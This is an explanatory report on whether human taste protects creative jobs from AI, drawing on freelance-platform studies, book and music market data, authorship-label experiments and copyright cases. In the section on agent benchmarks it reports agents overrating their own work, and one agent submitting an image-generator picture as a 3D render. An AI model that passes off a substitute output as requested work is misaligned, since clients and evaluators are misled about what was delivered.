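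The calculation also assumes that the drafts differ. If a model keeps producing much the same cover, *s* is small, and even someone with excellent taste gains little by choosing among them. The sameness of AI work therefore makes choosing less valuable, though people sometimes treat it as good news for those with taste. The ability to ask for something that isn't among the drafts, which is part of vision, becomes more valuable.

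### Valuable taste and the number of jobs

Taste can become more valuable while jobs disappear, as with henryaj's creative director, who uses Claude instead of three juniors. Orders might grow enough to keep all four employed, depending on how far prices fall and how much more clients buy in response.

Suppose the director earns £80,000 and each junior £30,000, so the team costs £170,000 a year. With £10,000 of AI, the director alone produces the same work for £90,000. If competition passes the whole saving on to clients, the price falls by 47 per cent and orders grow by a factor of (170/90)^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. Each person now does the work of four, so this factor is also the number of people employed for every four employed before.

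| Price elasticity | Growth in orders | People employed, from four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.9 times | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.6 times | 3.6 |
| 2.2 | 4 times | 4 |

An elasticity of 2.2 is possible, since some products sell far more when they get cheaper. But all four jobs would now be directors' jobs, and the juniors would have to be able to do them. If demand for scarce taste raises directors' pay to £120,000, the price falls by only 24 per cent, and it would take an elasticity of about 5.2 to keep four people in work. Higher pay for taste limits how far the price of the work can fall, and so reduces the number of extra commissions.

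In many trades, the creative work is also a small part of what the customer buys. If a novel costs £15,000 to publish and its cover costs £600, a free cover would cut the total by 4 per cent, and publishers wouldn't release four times as many novels as a result. Demand is more likely to grow through new uses, such as fresh covers for old books or different covers for different readers. Hill suggests that cheap machine evaluation could grow in the same way, as organisations judge a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. But machines would do the extra judging, so it wouldn't create jobs for the juniors.

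henryaj thinks that jobs for real tastemakers, such as leading fashion designers and editorial directors, are much rarer than people assume, and that readers' limited attention restricts how much more work they could usefully do. David Droga, a former chief executive of the agency group Accenture Song, reaches a similar picture from a more cheerful direction. In Wharton's *AI, Taste, and the Future of Creativity*, he argues that much of what people call creative in advertising, architecture and journalism is formulaic, and that AI will clear away the "mediocre middle" and help people with talent do more. He may be right about the work. But the middle of a profession is where most of its members earn their living, and clearing it away is precisely what the others are afraid of.

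Su doubts that taste will protect even the people who are counting on it. He compares it to prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests so that a model gives useful answers. Two years ago, journalists called that the durable profession of the future, because engineers were writing more prompts and good ones were hard to write. Then models improved until ordinary requests worked. Su grants that anyone with the taste of Steve Jobs will become more powerful than ever. But he says the product managers he has worked with who dress like Jobs all believe they have his taste, and he thinks none of them do.

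The comparison fits much of craft taste. Someone who spots clumsy lettering on an AI-generated cover is making up for a weakness in the model, as prompt engineers did, and will have less to do when the lettering improves. It fits less well with deciding what a publisher should stand for, because that work never existed to make up for faults in the software. Also, one failed forecast that a skill would last is only weak evidence that the next such forecast will fail.

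### Where the next art directors come from

The directors in these examples often learned their trade by doing the work that AI is taking over. The programmer Lemmer-Webber argues in *But where does taste come from?* (2026) that people develop taste in a practice by doing it, through failures, lucky accidents and weaknesses that they work around until these become a style. She thinks people draw the wrong lesson from Rick Rubin and Steve Jobs, who chose among practitioners with exceptional taste of their own. In her view, someone who directs a language model is directing "the averages", and so needs more taste than Rubin did.

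She also suspects that using AI dulls taste. Her example is an essay called *Taste Is All That's Left*, which readers complained sounded machine-written. Its writer reread it, was appalled, and blamed a year of reading AI text every day. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a director's *r* may fall if she spends her days looking at AI drafts, a risk the arithmetic above leaves out.

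Even juniors who want to practise may find that nobody will pay them to. In Kellogg Insight (2026), the economist Luis Rayo describes the traditional bargain, in which trainees produce more than they earn in exchange for training. AI now does many of the chores that trainees used to offer in return. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models the same threat to training in tacit knowledge, which novices can acquire only by working alongside an expert. Taste is largely knowledge of this kind.

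*Training in the Age of AI* works out when the bargain survives by comparing the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, the career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose a trained illustrator produces £80,000 of work a year and a novice must produce £20,000 to outperform AI. The ratio is 4, so the guarantee holds. If AI improves until the novice must produce £40,000, while the expert's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2. The expert then has less to teach that anyone would pay for, and further progress in AI could destroy the career path. Apprenticeships in taste, like the art director's fee, therefore depend on how far a skilled person stays ahead of AI.

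If firms do stop training people, they won't run short of judgement for years. In Gan's model, the number of senior evaluators doesn't change until the missing trainees would have become senior. In an illustrative scenario, it then takes about another 21 years to fall halfway to its eventual level. Meanwhile, each firm has an incentive to save money on juniors and hire experienced people whom others have trained. Gan's data end in 2025, which is far too early to test these predictions.

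In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the tasks required professional judgement and knowledge of the context than when the tasks were standardised. That supports the idea that judgement protects jobs, at least in managers' minds. But the managers also expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, most strongly for juniors and also for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted instead that firms would want more experienced people to supervise the machines. The survey measured intentions, and only 80 of the firms provided media services, so it is weak evidence about creative work in particular.

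According to *Dream machine* (2026), the animation studio Aardman and the games companies Larian, Games Workshop and Jagex have committed to keeping junior roles that AI could absorb, because they will need experienced people later. It also describes apprentices who no longer draw the in-between frames of an animation but instead judge the ones AI produces, with a senior colleague teaching them how. Lemmer-Webber would presumably doubt that anyone can learn to judge a movement without having drawn one. Nguyen is a partial counterexample, because she learned her typefaces by looking at posters.

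Nguyen's history of British design shows that this is an old disagreement. The publicly funded schools that followed Ewart's motion of 1835 embraced the machine, while the Arts and Crafts movement insisted that designers return to making things by hand. But according to Nguyen, both sides regarded taste as a national responsibility. This makes sense for a skill that every firm wants but none wants to pay to teach, and *Dream machine* compares it to the training credits that some states attach to incentives for investing in AI. The parallel is weaker on whether graduates would find work, because a Victorian loom could only weave the patterns designers chose, while AI can also suggest patterns and recommend one.

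## What has happened to creative jobs and pay so far?

If taste protects work, clients should have stopped paying for routine commissions, such as product descriptions and plain translations, since AI arrived, but kept hiring the people with the best taste. These are separate predictions about which jobs disappear and which workers lose income, and the first can be right even if the second is wrong.

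Freelance platforms provide the earliest evidence because clients can cut back by not posting the next job, whereas a company that wants fewer staff designers has to make somebody redundant. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*, in which three economists summarise their research on Upwork, one of the largest platforms, warns that conventional employment statistics may miss the early effects of AI. But a games studio's staff artists and an orchestra's players hardly appear on these platforms, so the results may not apply to them. Surveys can't fill that gap. An illustrator who says she fears for her job may still have it, and the German managers whom Rost and Stephany asked about juniors were describing plans.

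### Writing, translation and illustration after ChatGPT

To isolate AI's effect, researchers measure how much the work that AI can do changed after a model's release, then subtract the change in work that it can't do, because a recession or a new fashion for freelancing should affect both:

effect of AI = change in exposed work − change in unexposed work

If posts for copywriters fall by 30 per cent while posts for work not exposed to AI fall by 10 per cent, the method attributes the other 20 percentage points to AI.

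*Who Is AI Replacing* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) compared posts for different kinds of jobs on a leading freelance platform. It used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Writing posts fell most, by about 30 per cent. Posts for image-making fell by 17 per cent after image generators were released. Freelancers faced more competition for the jobs that were left, though the journal version also found that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and better paid.

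In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), who also wrote the Brookings summary, compared freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected strongly with freelancers in less affected ones. Those in the strongly affected occupations won 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned 5 per cent less. Freelancers in visual occupations saw similar effects after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. *AI and Jobs* (2023), which covered May 2022 to October 2023, found that freelance translators also had less work and lower earnings after ChatGPT came out.

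The 21 per cent fall is a fall in job posts, many of which never lead to a hire. A copywriter who sees fewer posts can also apply for a larger share of them or take editing work instead. The smaller figures, such as the 2 per cent fall, are closer to what happened to people's incomes, at least in the first months. They are averages, so a few freelancers could have lost nearly all their income.

Bloomberry simply counted job posts on Upwork and found that writing and translation jobs had dropped by early 2024, but graphic design and video production jobs had not. This needn't contradict the 17 per cent fall in image-making, because graphic design includes more than making pictures, and a category can hold steady while falling behind comparable work that is growing.

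### Interest rates, advertising and streaming

ChatGPT appeared during a bad period for people who sell creative work. Central banks had been raising interest rates since early 2022, which left start-ups with less to spend. Many companies were cutting their advertising, and streaming services were starting to order fewer new series after several years of commissioning freely. Anyone who only compared 2021 with 2023 would mistake the effects of these changes for effects of AI.

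Subtracting the change in unexposed work corrects for hard times only if they hit both kinds of work equally, and they may not have. A start-up short of cash might well stop paying for blog posts before it stops paying for bookkeeping. The timing gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of money caused the declines. Image-making declined after the image generators came out, and writing declined after ChatGPT, which came out months later. A shortage of money would have had to reach illustrators and writers in the same order. Falling advertising budgets would also explain a decline in slogan writing better than a decline in document translation.

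The method can also give wrong results because exposed and unexposed work affect each other. Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which freelancers in threatened fields, such as copywriting and translation, were far more likely than others to move into new categories. Their arrival makes it harder to earn a living in those categories too, so a comparison of earnings will understate the harm. But if clients save money on copy and spend it on other freelancers, a comparison of job posts will overstate the harm.

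AI is still the most plausible cause of most of the gap that opened in 2022 and 2023, but the same may not be true of film and television. An animator who lost her job in 2023 may have lost it because a streaming service ordered fewer cartoons. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, but that timing isn't evidence either way.

### The smallest jobs

The more recent figures from freelance platforms are mostly raw counts with no comparison group. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, collects many of them. In early 2026, Upwork's managers acknowledged that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, such as those for an event poster or the translation of an ordinary document. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories. Writing fell by 32 per cent and translation by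 20 per cent.

IT and networking fell by 27 per cent, more than translation, so the declines aren't limited to creative work. Some may have little to do with AI, since clients can also leave a platform over its fees or because they have less to spend.

Beginners lost the most work. Entry-level projects made up nearly 15 per cent of Upwork's total in 2024 and less than 9 per cent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 their number fell by 29.3 per cent, while the market as a whole shrank by 19.1 per cent. Entry-level work therefore fell by roughly 13 per cent relative to the whole market (0.707/0.809 ≈ 0.87). This is a crude version of the economists' subtraction, but it removes whatever affected the whole platform.

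Upwork has an interest in reassuring its users, and its *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* calls the substitution "real, but limited and transitional" and says it falls on the lowest-value, most transactional jobs. The later figures fit the claim about which jobs are affected well, but "limited and transitional" looks optimistic now that nearly every category has declined.

Some new work has appeared. Contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork were up 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while average income per contract was down 13 per cent. Total spending on such work therefore rose by about 65 per cent (1.9 × 0.87), shared among many more people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a report written with Upwork, found in November that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Pay per contract can still fall,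 because a project can pay more than ordinary freelance work but less than it would have a year earlier.

### Were the best freelancers spared?

In a 2023 version of their paper, Hui and colleagues found no evidence that a record of good work reduced freelancers' losses from AI. If anything, top freelancers lost more than others. The Brookings summary also describes the effects as worse for experienced freelancers.

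That version covered only the first months after ChatGPT, when clients might have been experimenting, but a longer study had a similar result. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They measured how well a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings predicted who got hired, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 per cent, and the combined predictive power of those signals fell by about 7.8 per cent. Hourly rate became a better predictor.

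"Commodity" is too strong a word, because the predictive power of credentials fell by only 7.8 per cent and clients still care a good deal about who they hire. But people who are counting on taste would expect the opposite change. If AI had cut the cost of everything except taste, clients should have become choosier about credentials and more willing to pay for the best. UCLA Anderson Review reports that demand for higher-priced freelancers didn't rise, while cheaper ones won 7.9 per cent more contracts in the types of job most exposed to AI.

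Cheap freelancers gained even as entry-level posts disappeared. This is possible because "entry-level" describes the experience a client asks for, and an experienced freelancer can still be cheap, perhaps because she lives where rents are low or has cut her rate to stay in work.

Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in how clients choose from a change in the jobs clients post. If clients now use a chatbot for the demanding part of a project and hire somebody to tidy up the result, they have less reason to pay for an expert. Taste would still matter, but the client would supply it. Some of the best freelancers may also have withdrawn. In the research that Knowledge at Wharton describes, total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady, but people who had been active there before ChatGPT submitted 51 to 62 per cent fewer bids afterwards.

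Client ratings don't measure taste, since a designer can earn five stars by answering messages quickly and delivering on time. Nobody has grouped freelancers by taste and tracked their incomes. Price and experience are imperfect measures of taste too, but if taste were scarce and in demand, one would expect some sign of it among expensive freelancers. So far there is none in the categories exposed to AI as a group. Some individuals have done well, such as a senior marketing consultant, mentioned by Huxiu, who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised her hourly rate by 20 per cent.

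The prediction about jobs has held up fairly well, unlike the prediction about workers. One reason may be that skilled people did a lot of routine work. A copywriter with a talent for campaign ideas might get two good campaigns a year and earn 60 per cent of her income from product descriptions. If half of that routine work disappears, she loses 30 per cent of her income, even if no machine can match her campaign work.

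The other likely reason is that AI helps weaker freelancers catch up, as can happen at first in the model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. The Upwork data run to March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and still look like that early stage.

### Stock images and new books

Freelancers make things to order, whereas sellers of stock images make pictures first and hope somebody will buy them. In December 2022, a large stock-image marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-generated pictures. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) explains that the marketplace required labels on these pictures and kept them out of certain markets. Researchers could therefore compare markets that admitted AI images with markets that didn't, on the same site and at the same time. Interest rates and advertising budgets are less likely to distort this comparison, since they would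 have to affect the markets for some subjects and not others.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found that AI images substituted for other images and crowded out their production. Buyers benefited because the quality and variety of images rose, both among those on sale and among those sold. Variety can rise even though models often repeat themselves, because a fairly conventional picture can still add something the catalogue lacked. For example, a designer who searches for an empty hotel dining room at dusk may now find a dozen rather similar pictures instead of none.

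According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, Amazon was adding between 80,000 and 100,000 new e-books a month in 2020 and early 2021. The figure rose to about 120,000 by late 2022, just before ChatGPT, and to about 300,000 by late 2025, so a little of the growth came before ChatGPT.

Reimers and Waldfogel, in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, used AI-detection software to identify books containing machine-written text. These made up more than half of the releases in 2025. Their average quality, measured by how much people used them, was lower than that of other books, and their growing share accounts for the fall in the overall average. Most of the difference arises because people who publish with AI tend to be those whose books would have found fewer readers anyway. This gives some support to the idea that a writer's own ability still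 matters when everyone has the same tool.

Readers gained a little from the surge in AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that these books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7 per cent in 2025. The gain is small given that AI books made up more than half of the year's new titles, but many of the extra books had some value, though their quality was modest.

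For human authors, the number of AI books may matter more than their quality. Suppose a hundred novelists in some genre sell a thousand copies each. If a thousand AI novels then appear and sell only a hundred copies each, together they sell as many copies as all the novelists. Unless readers buy twice as many books, the novelists lose some of their income. Peter Krass, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research that concluded AI had changed the book market without competing on quality, "displacing revenue and top ranks through sheer volume of books alone."

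The same research found that, among the 50 best-selling books, those with substantial AI text took 45 per cent of it from rare expressions in existing books. One was "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". An editor with craft taste would have cut that line, but the book still sold well.

### AI agents on real commissions

Market data show what clients have stopped buying, but not whether AI could have done the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents directly on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and games. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver finished work.

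Three people then compared the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeded if most of them thought a reasonable client would accept its version and that it met the brief at least as well as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, which is a problem of taste. The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each rejected 97.5 per cent of the work at random would agree 95 per cent of the time.

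At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The score has risen quickly since.

| Date of result | Agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

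According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), the November scores come from a comparison that Anthropic published. Some of the earlier improvement is due to a better setup for the agents. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had at least $50, up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. They also had a second agent that criticised their drafts as a demanding client would, which helped because agents tended to overrate their own work.

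Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in the 2025 agents' work into four groups, and one piece of work could fall into more than one. The work was of poor quality in 45.6 per cent of cases and incomplete in 35.7 per cent. Files were corrupt or unusable in 17.6 per cent, and in 14.8 per cent the parts didn't match, as when a house changed shape from one view to the next.

Incomplete, unusable and mismatched pieces, such as an eight-second video when the client ordered eight minutes, are failures of execution rather than taste. Their shares add up to 68 per cent, so at most 68 per cent of pieces had any of these faults. At least about 54 per cent did, because nearly every piece had some fault and only 45.6 per cent were of poor quality. That leaves between 32 and 46 per cent that failed on quality alone. Even these weren't all failures of taste, since the examples include robotic voice-overs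 and childlike drawings made of basic shapes, which someone with excellent taste but little technical skill could also produce.

Those proportions have probably changed. An agent that no longer delivers corrupt files still has to get the design right, so taste may account for more of the remaining failures. In July, Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. That could be due to poor taste in craftsmanship or clumsy use of the software. GPT-5.5's bathroom was a clearer case, because the agent submitted a handsome picture from an image generator instead of a proper render, and its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

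An AI judge built to replace the human evaluators often missed faults of this kind. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3 per cent. The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's poor computer skills, because it has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch the fake bathroom. So some of what looks like bad taste in an AI judge may be a failure to examine the work properly.

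Most of the early successes were creative projects, including logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game. This is some evidence against the expectation that creative work will hold out longest. However, one good image or recording can complete these jobs, while an architect's commission takes many files that have to be consistent with one another, which depends more on accuracy than taste.

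Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace a freelancer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, point out that the tasks in tests like this are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, though a designer may spend much of her time working out what the client wants.

Cost also limits how much of this work an agent would take. In July, each Fable 5 project had a budget of up to $150. Suppose a client tries the agent first and hires a professional if it fails. If the agent spends the whole budget and succeeds 15.8 per cent of the time, this saves money only on projects that would otherwise cost more than $150/0.158, or about $950. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the threshold falls to about $360, before counting the time it takes to check the work. Half of the projects in the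 index cost $200 or less. Yet small jobs are the ones that have been disappearing from Upwork, probably because clients who want something like a poster ask an ordinary chatbot rather than an elaborate agent, and use the result if it looks all right.

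## Do buyers pay for human authorship itself?

Some clients would turn down the chatbot's poster even if it looked all right, because they want one that a person made. If enough buyers feel this way, human work could survive even if AI became better at every part of it. That depends on how much extra these buyers will pay and whether they can tell if a person made the work.

### Reasons to want a human maker

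A widow who reads another widow's memoir may want contact with someone who has been through the same thing. The buyer of a hand-stitched quilt may be paying for the months of effort in it. A collector may want a print because only twelve exist, or because guests will recognise the artist. Some people refuse AI pictures on ethical grounds, for example because developers trained the models on artists' work without permission. A film studio with none of these motives may still want a human screenwriter, because in the United States nobody can own the copyright in a script that AI wrote by itself.

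Buyers who want status mostly help artists who are already famous, whereas buyers with ethical objections help unknown illustrators just as much. Scarcity hardly requires a human maker, since somebody could print one copy of an AI picture and delete the file. AI-assisted work may also satisfy buyers who value effort. *Struggle Premium* (2026) cites research in which drawing attention to the human labour behind AI-assisted art increased its perceived authenticity more than imperfections did.

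### Swapping the labels

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how far an authorship label alone changes people's judgement. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells in 99 styles the same dull story about a quarrel on a bus. They took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people and 13 AI models chose which version fitted the style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw them swapped.

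| Judges | AI version chosen: no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the difference between the last two columns, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. This is the effect of swapping both labels at once. Accurate labels reduced people's preference for the AI versions by 7.5 points, enough to turn a slight lead into a roughly even split.

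The models' reasons also changed with the labels. With correct labels, they chose GPT-4's Cockney version in 9 of 39 trials, and one praised the human version's "deep commitment" to the accent. With the labels reversed, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39, and another model called the human one "nearly incomprehensible". Haverals and Martin suggest that preference training teaches models to defer to people. Some AI judges favour AI work when its source is unlabelled, but these models chose it less often when it was labelled as AI work. A writing competition that showed an AI judge each entrant's declaration about AI might therefore put entrants who honestly declared using it at a disadvantage.

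The figure for people may be too high. The human label named Queneau, so some participants may have deferred to his fame rather than to human authorship. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and found much the same bias, but only in AI models. Participants were asked which passage fitted a style, so choosing Queneau's doesn't mean they would want to buy it.

A label can also make human art more attractive without making AI art less so. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners gave music an average liking score of 3.15 when it was labeled a soundtrack, 2.87 when it was labeled AI, and 2.89 when it had no label. The AI label had no measurable effect on liking, and neither label changed how intense people found the emotion. If this holds more widely, musicians have more to gain from advertising that they are human than from exposing AI competitors. But "soundtrack"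 also suggests a film with a budget, which may have raised the score by itself.

### What people say and what they pay

In *Struggle Premium*, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person. A survey answer doesn't commit anyone to paying, but Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people would act on such a preference. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of Jason Brown, a creative-writing professor, and recruited 654 people to read it. Half knew AI had written the story, and the other half thought a person had. Participants received $3.50, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), and then decided how much money they would give up and how much work they would do to finish reading.

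In a study by Abel and Johnson, people who knew that AI had written a story rated it significantly lower, but there was no difference in how long they spent reading it or in what they would pay or do to reach the end. Stuff (2025) reports that almost 40 per cent of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI than for the same story by a person. Abel and Johnson concluded that many people "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

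This experiment is better evidence than a survey, but with about 327 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small premium. People who have started a story also want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. In a bookshop, they decide before they have read much, so the author's name may matter more.

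Sales of stock images suggest the same. The marketplace that admitted AI pictures in 2022 required labels on them, but the AI pictures still crowded out others. But its customers were choosing pictures for brochures or websites, and they might care more about who made a painting for their own wall.

### Favourite pictures and hidden tracks

In late 2024, a popular blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and asked readers which ones people had made. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people, half of whom got no more than 60 per cent right. Participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to say a person had made a picture if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between pictures and between participants. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite. In every group, including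 the most hostile, at least a third had a favourite that was made by AI but that they believed a person had made.

The study can't show whether believing that a person made a picture makes people enjoy it more, or whether enjoying it leads them to that belief. A seller who hides the use of AI benefits either way, because a buyer who loves the picture is unlikely to suspect that AI was used.

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, similarly reports that 74 per cent of people who stream music think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated tracks. Yet nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other streaming services in October had at least one such track in their library.

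That sounds like more AI music than it is. If each track in a library has the same chance *p* of being AI, the chance that a library of 100 tracks contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This reaches 57 per cent when *p* is only 0.84 per cent. Most of these listeners may have heard one or two AI songs among a hundred human ones. They didn't necessarily know those songs were made by AI, and 80 per cent of people in the same survey wanted AI music to be labelled.

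The supply of AI music is growing much faster than listening to it. Fully AI-generated tracks made up half of new uploads to Deezer by July 2026, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. A Korean report, *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다* (송, 2026), puts the number at about 90,000 a day but their share of listening at only 1 to 3 per cent. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so the low share doesn't show that listeners have rejected them. It had excluded more than 42 million by October, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

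Deezer also plans to let users remove AI music from their searches by the end of 2026. In the survey, 41 per cent of people who stream music said they would like to filter it out. The number who turn the filter on will be better evidence of how much they care.

Book buyers get less help, because when Amazon introduced a disclosure rule in 2023, self-publishers had to tell the company about AI-generated text, but Amazon didn't tell readers. Specialists can miss AI-generated text too. Prospect's *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* describes literary prizes going to apparently AI-generated stories. If disclosing AI use makes work less popular, sellers have a reason to leave the label off, so labels are reliable only if somebody checks them.

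### Novels, concerts and cereal boxes

Suppose 6,000 people would buy the hotel novel, but one in ten would refuse it if they knew AI had drawn the cover. The publisher makes £3 a copy. If every buyer knew, she would lose 600 sales, or £1,800, so it would be worth paying the extra £595 for a human designer. If only one buyer in ten knew, she would lose 60 sales, or £180, and the AI cover would make her more money. The designer is worth the extra £595 only if at least about a third of buyers would know that the other cover was made by AI.

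A concert needs no label to show that a human is performing, because the audience can watch the pianist. Novelists also have some protection, since their names are on their books and readers may have followed them for years. But the person named on the cover may not have written the book. Celebrities have long sold memoirs written by ghostwriters to fans who want contact with the celebrity. If AI replaces the ghostwriter on the next memoir, many of those fans may not mind.

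Hardly anyone asks who designed a cereal box or composed the music in a dentist's waiting room. The company that commissions the box knows, but it mainly wants to sell cereal. It may hire a person to avoid a scandal over using AI, but that risk matters only if customers are likely to find out. Someone choosing a stock image may see that it is labeled as AI-generated, but people who read the brochure it appears in don't see the label.

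People who want background music for a purpose may care little about who made it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 60.5 per cent of choices for calm music favoured the AI track. Of the 34 people who preferred it, 32 thought a person had composed it. They may have cared about having a human composer, but about three-quarters of all participants made the same mistake, so the result may mostly reflect how human the track sounded.

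Even fans who object to AI accept some uses of it. In Wendel's survey, 54 per cent thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, but 45 per cent accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering one. Singers and songwriters can therefore expect more loyalty from fans than the engineers who work on their records can.

### Copyright and human choice

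The law can make a human author valuable even to buyers who don't care who made the work, because copyright requires one. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture his program, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court agreed that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create*, 2026).

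The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, which leaves the rule in place. But Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI’s Authorship Question* points out that the denial isn't a ruling on the merits, so the court could still take up the question in another case.

Because Thaler said the machine had worked alone, the case didn't settle how much a person has to contribute to get a copyright. The Copyright Office had concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users enough control over current systems to make them authors, however many times they revise the prompts. Under the report, a person can hold a copyright in what she adds to an AI work or changes in it, if the contribution is creative enough, and in a creative selection and arrangement of AI material.

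The Office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic by Kristina Kashtanova with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. In 2023 it protected Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. In 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that Kent Keirsey made by repeatedly choosing parts of an AI picture for the software to redraw.

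Taste can therefore have legal value in the United States, but not every use of it does. If our publisher picks one cover from forty, she probably owns no copyright in the picture, however good her taste. If her art director combines pieces of six drafts into a new composition, the publisher may own the copyright in that arrangement, although a competitor could still copy any one of the pieces. Copyright law gives more protection to shaping a work than to choosing among finished ones, which matches the distinction Sharma drew.

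This rule gives firms a strong reason to involve people when the work itself is the product. If a machine wrote the hotel novel, a rival could legally sell the same text at half the price. Copying the cover would help the rival much less, because the cover is useful mainly for selling that book. But a firm can satisfy the rule by having one person substantially rewrite an AI draft, so it doesn't have to employ as many people as before. That person would own only her own contribution.

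The rule also varies by country. A 1988 British law protects some works that have no human author, and treats whoever arranged for their creation as the author. The government asked in 2024 whether to abolish that protection.

### Credit for a proof

Mathematicians are having a similar argument about credit, although theorems aren't sold like novels. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share was only 4 per cent in April. In 6 per cent of the August papers, mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

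The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026) lists among the values of mathematics that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that most publishers bar AI authors because software can't take responsibility. The blog also discusses an OpenAI paper that addresses a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and names only the company as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by saying that the whole company had contributed and that it would be unfair to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof.

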